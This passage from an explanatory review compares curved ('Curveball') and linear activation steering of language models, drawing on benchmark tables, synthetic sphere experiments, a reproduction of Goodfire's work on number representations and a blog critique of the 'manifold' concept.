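| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had a larger effect than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. On tone, it won three comparisons, lost four and tied one, and linear steering made Llama far ruder. These results are more mixed than the abstract suggests when it says Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering. The table also reports only how much the targeted behavior changed, so a method that made every reply both sad and wrong would score as well as one that changed only the mood.

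The team's synthetic data show more clearly when a curve helps. They placed two classes on spheres of different sizes in 512 dimensions. Curved and linear steering performed alike on gently curved spheres, but linear steering pushed points far from the data on tightly curved ones. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports the same pattern for personas in a language model, where curved and straight paths nearly coincided if the region between two personas was flat. It uses the ratio of the curved distance to the straight distance as a guide, and a ratio near 1 means that a straight vector will probably be enough.

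### Other explanations, a reproduction and a critique

Linear steering can also fail for a reason unrelated to the shape of the path. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in the steering vector along each direction. Across three families of models, steering along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. Removing those directions from an ordinary steering vector made the output up to 12 times less sensitive to the vector, which kept more than 97 per cent of its length. Steering with the edited vector still follows a straight line, so not every failure of linear steering is evidence for curves.

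The closest thing to an outside check is an independent reproduction of related work from Goodfire. In that work, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of random whole numbers and studied how it represents their average and spread. Steering in a straight line from one average to another also widened the spread of the model's predictions, which is leakage. Steering along the curve changed the average and kept the spread roughly constant. The reproduction found the same difference.

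Even with the original team's released code, the reproduction could not match the reported size of one effect, which concerned how well probes for in-between averages can be predicted from their neighbours. A drop in the complexity of the representation at the last layer disappeared when the probes were trained with a different algorithm. The reproduction did confirm the original's negative result that adding the curve for the average to the curve for the spread does not recover the activations for every combination of the two. The errors grew as both factors moved away from their starting values. Two good single-factor curves may therefore not be enough to edit both factors at once.

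Published criticism of the Wurgaft experiments has been mostly conceptual. *Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post written soon after the paper appeared, welcomes the results but objects that "manifold" is too loosely defined to explain why an edit along one should work. When asked on X for a definition, Goodfire replied that "manifolds are surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space", which the post considers correct but too weak. The post also objects that the paper gives no mathematical reason for the match between activations and answers, and that the fitted curves are only traces of the computation that produces them. It proposes its own theory but gives no experiment that would favour either account.

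The complaint about traces matters in practice because the data fix the weekday curve at only seven points, and the spline fills in everything between them. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own data, which for weekdays consist of 49 distinct facts in many wordings, and claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation exists. One could test the interpolation directly on the ages task by fitting the curve to the even ages alone, steering to the point halfway between 40 and 42, and checking whether the model answers 41.
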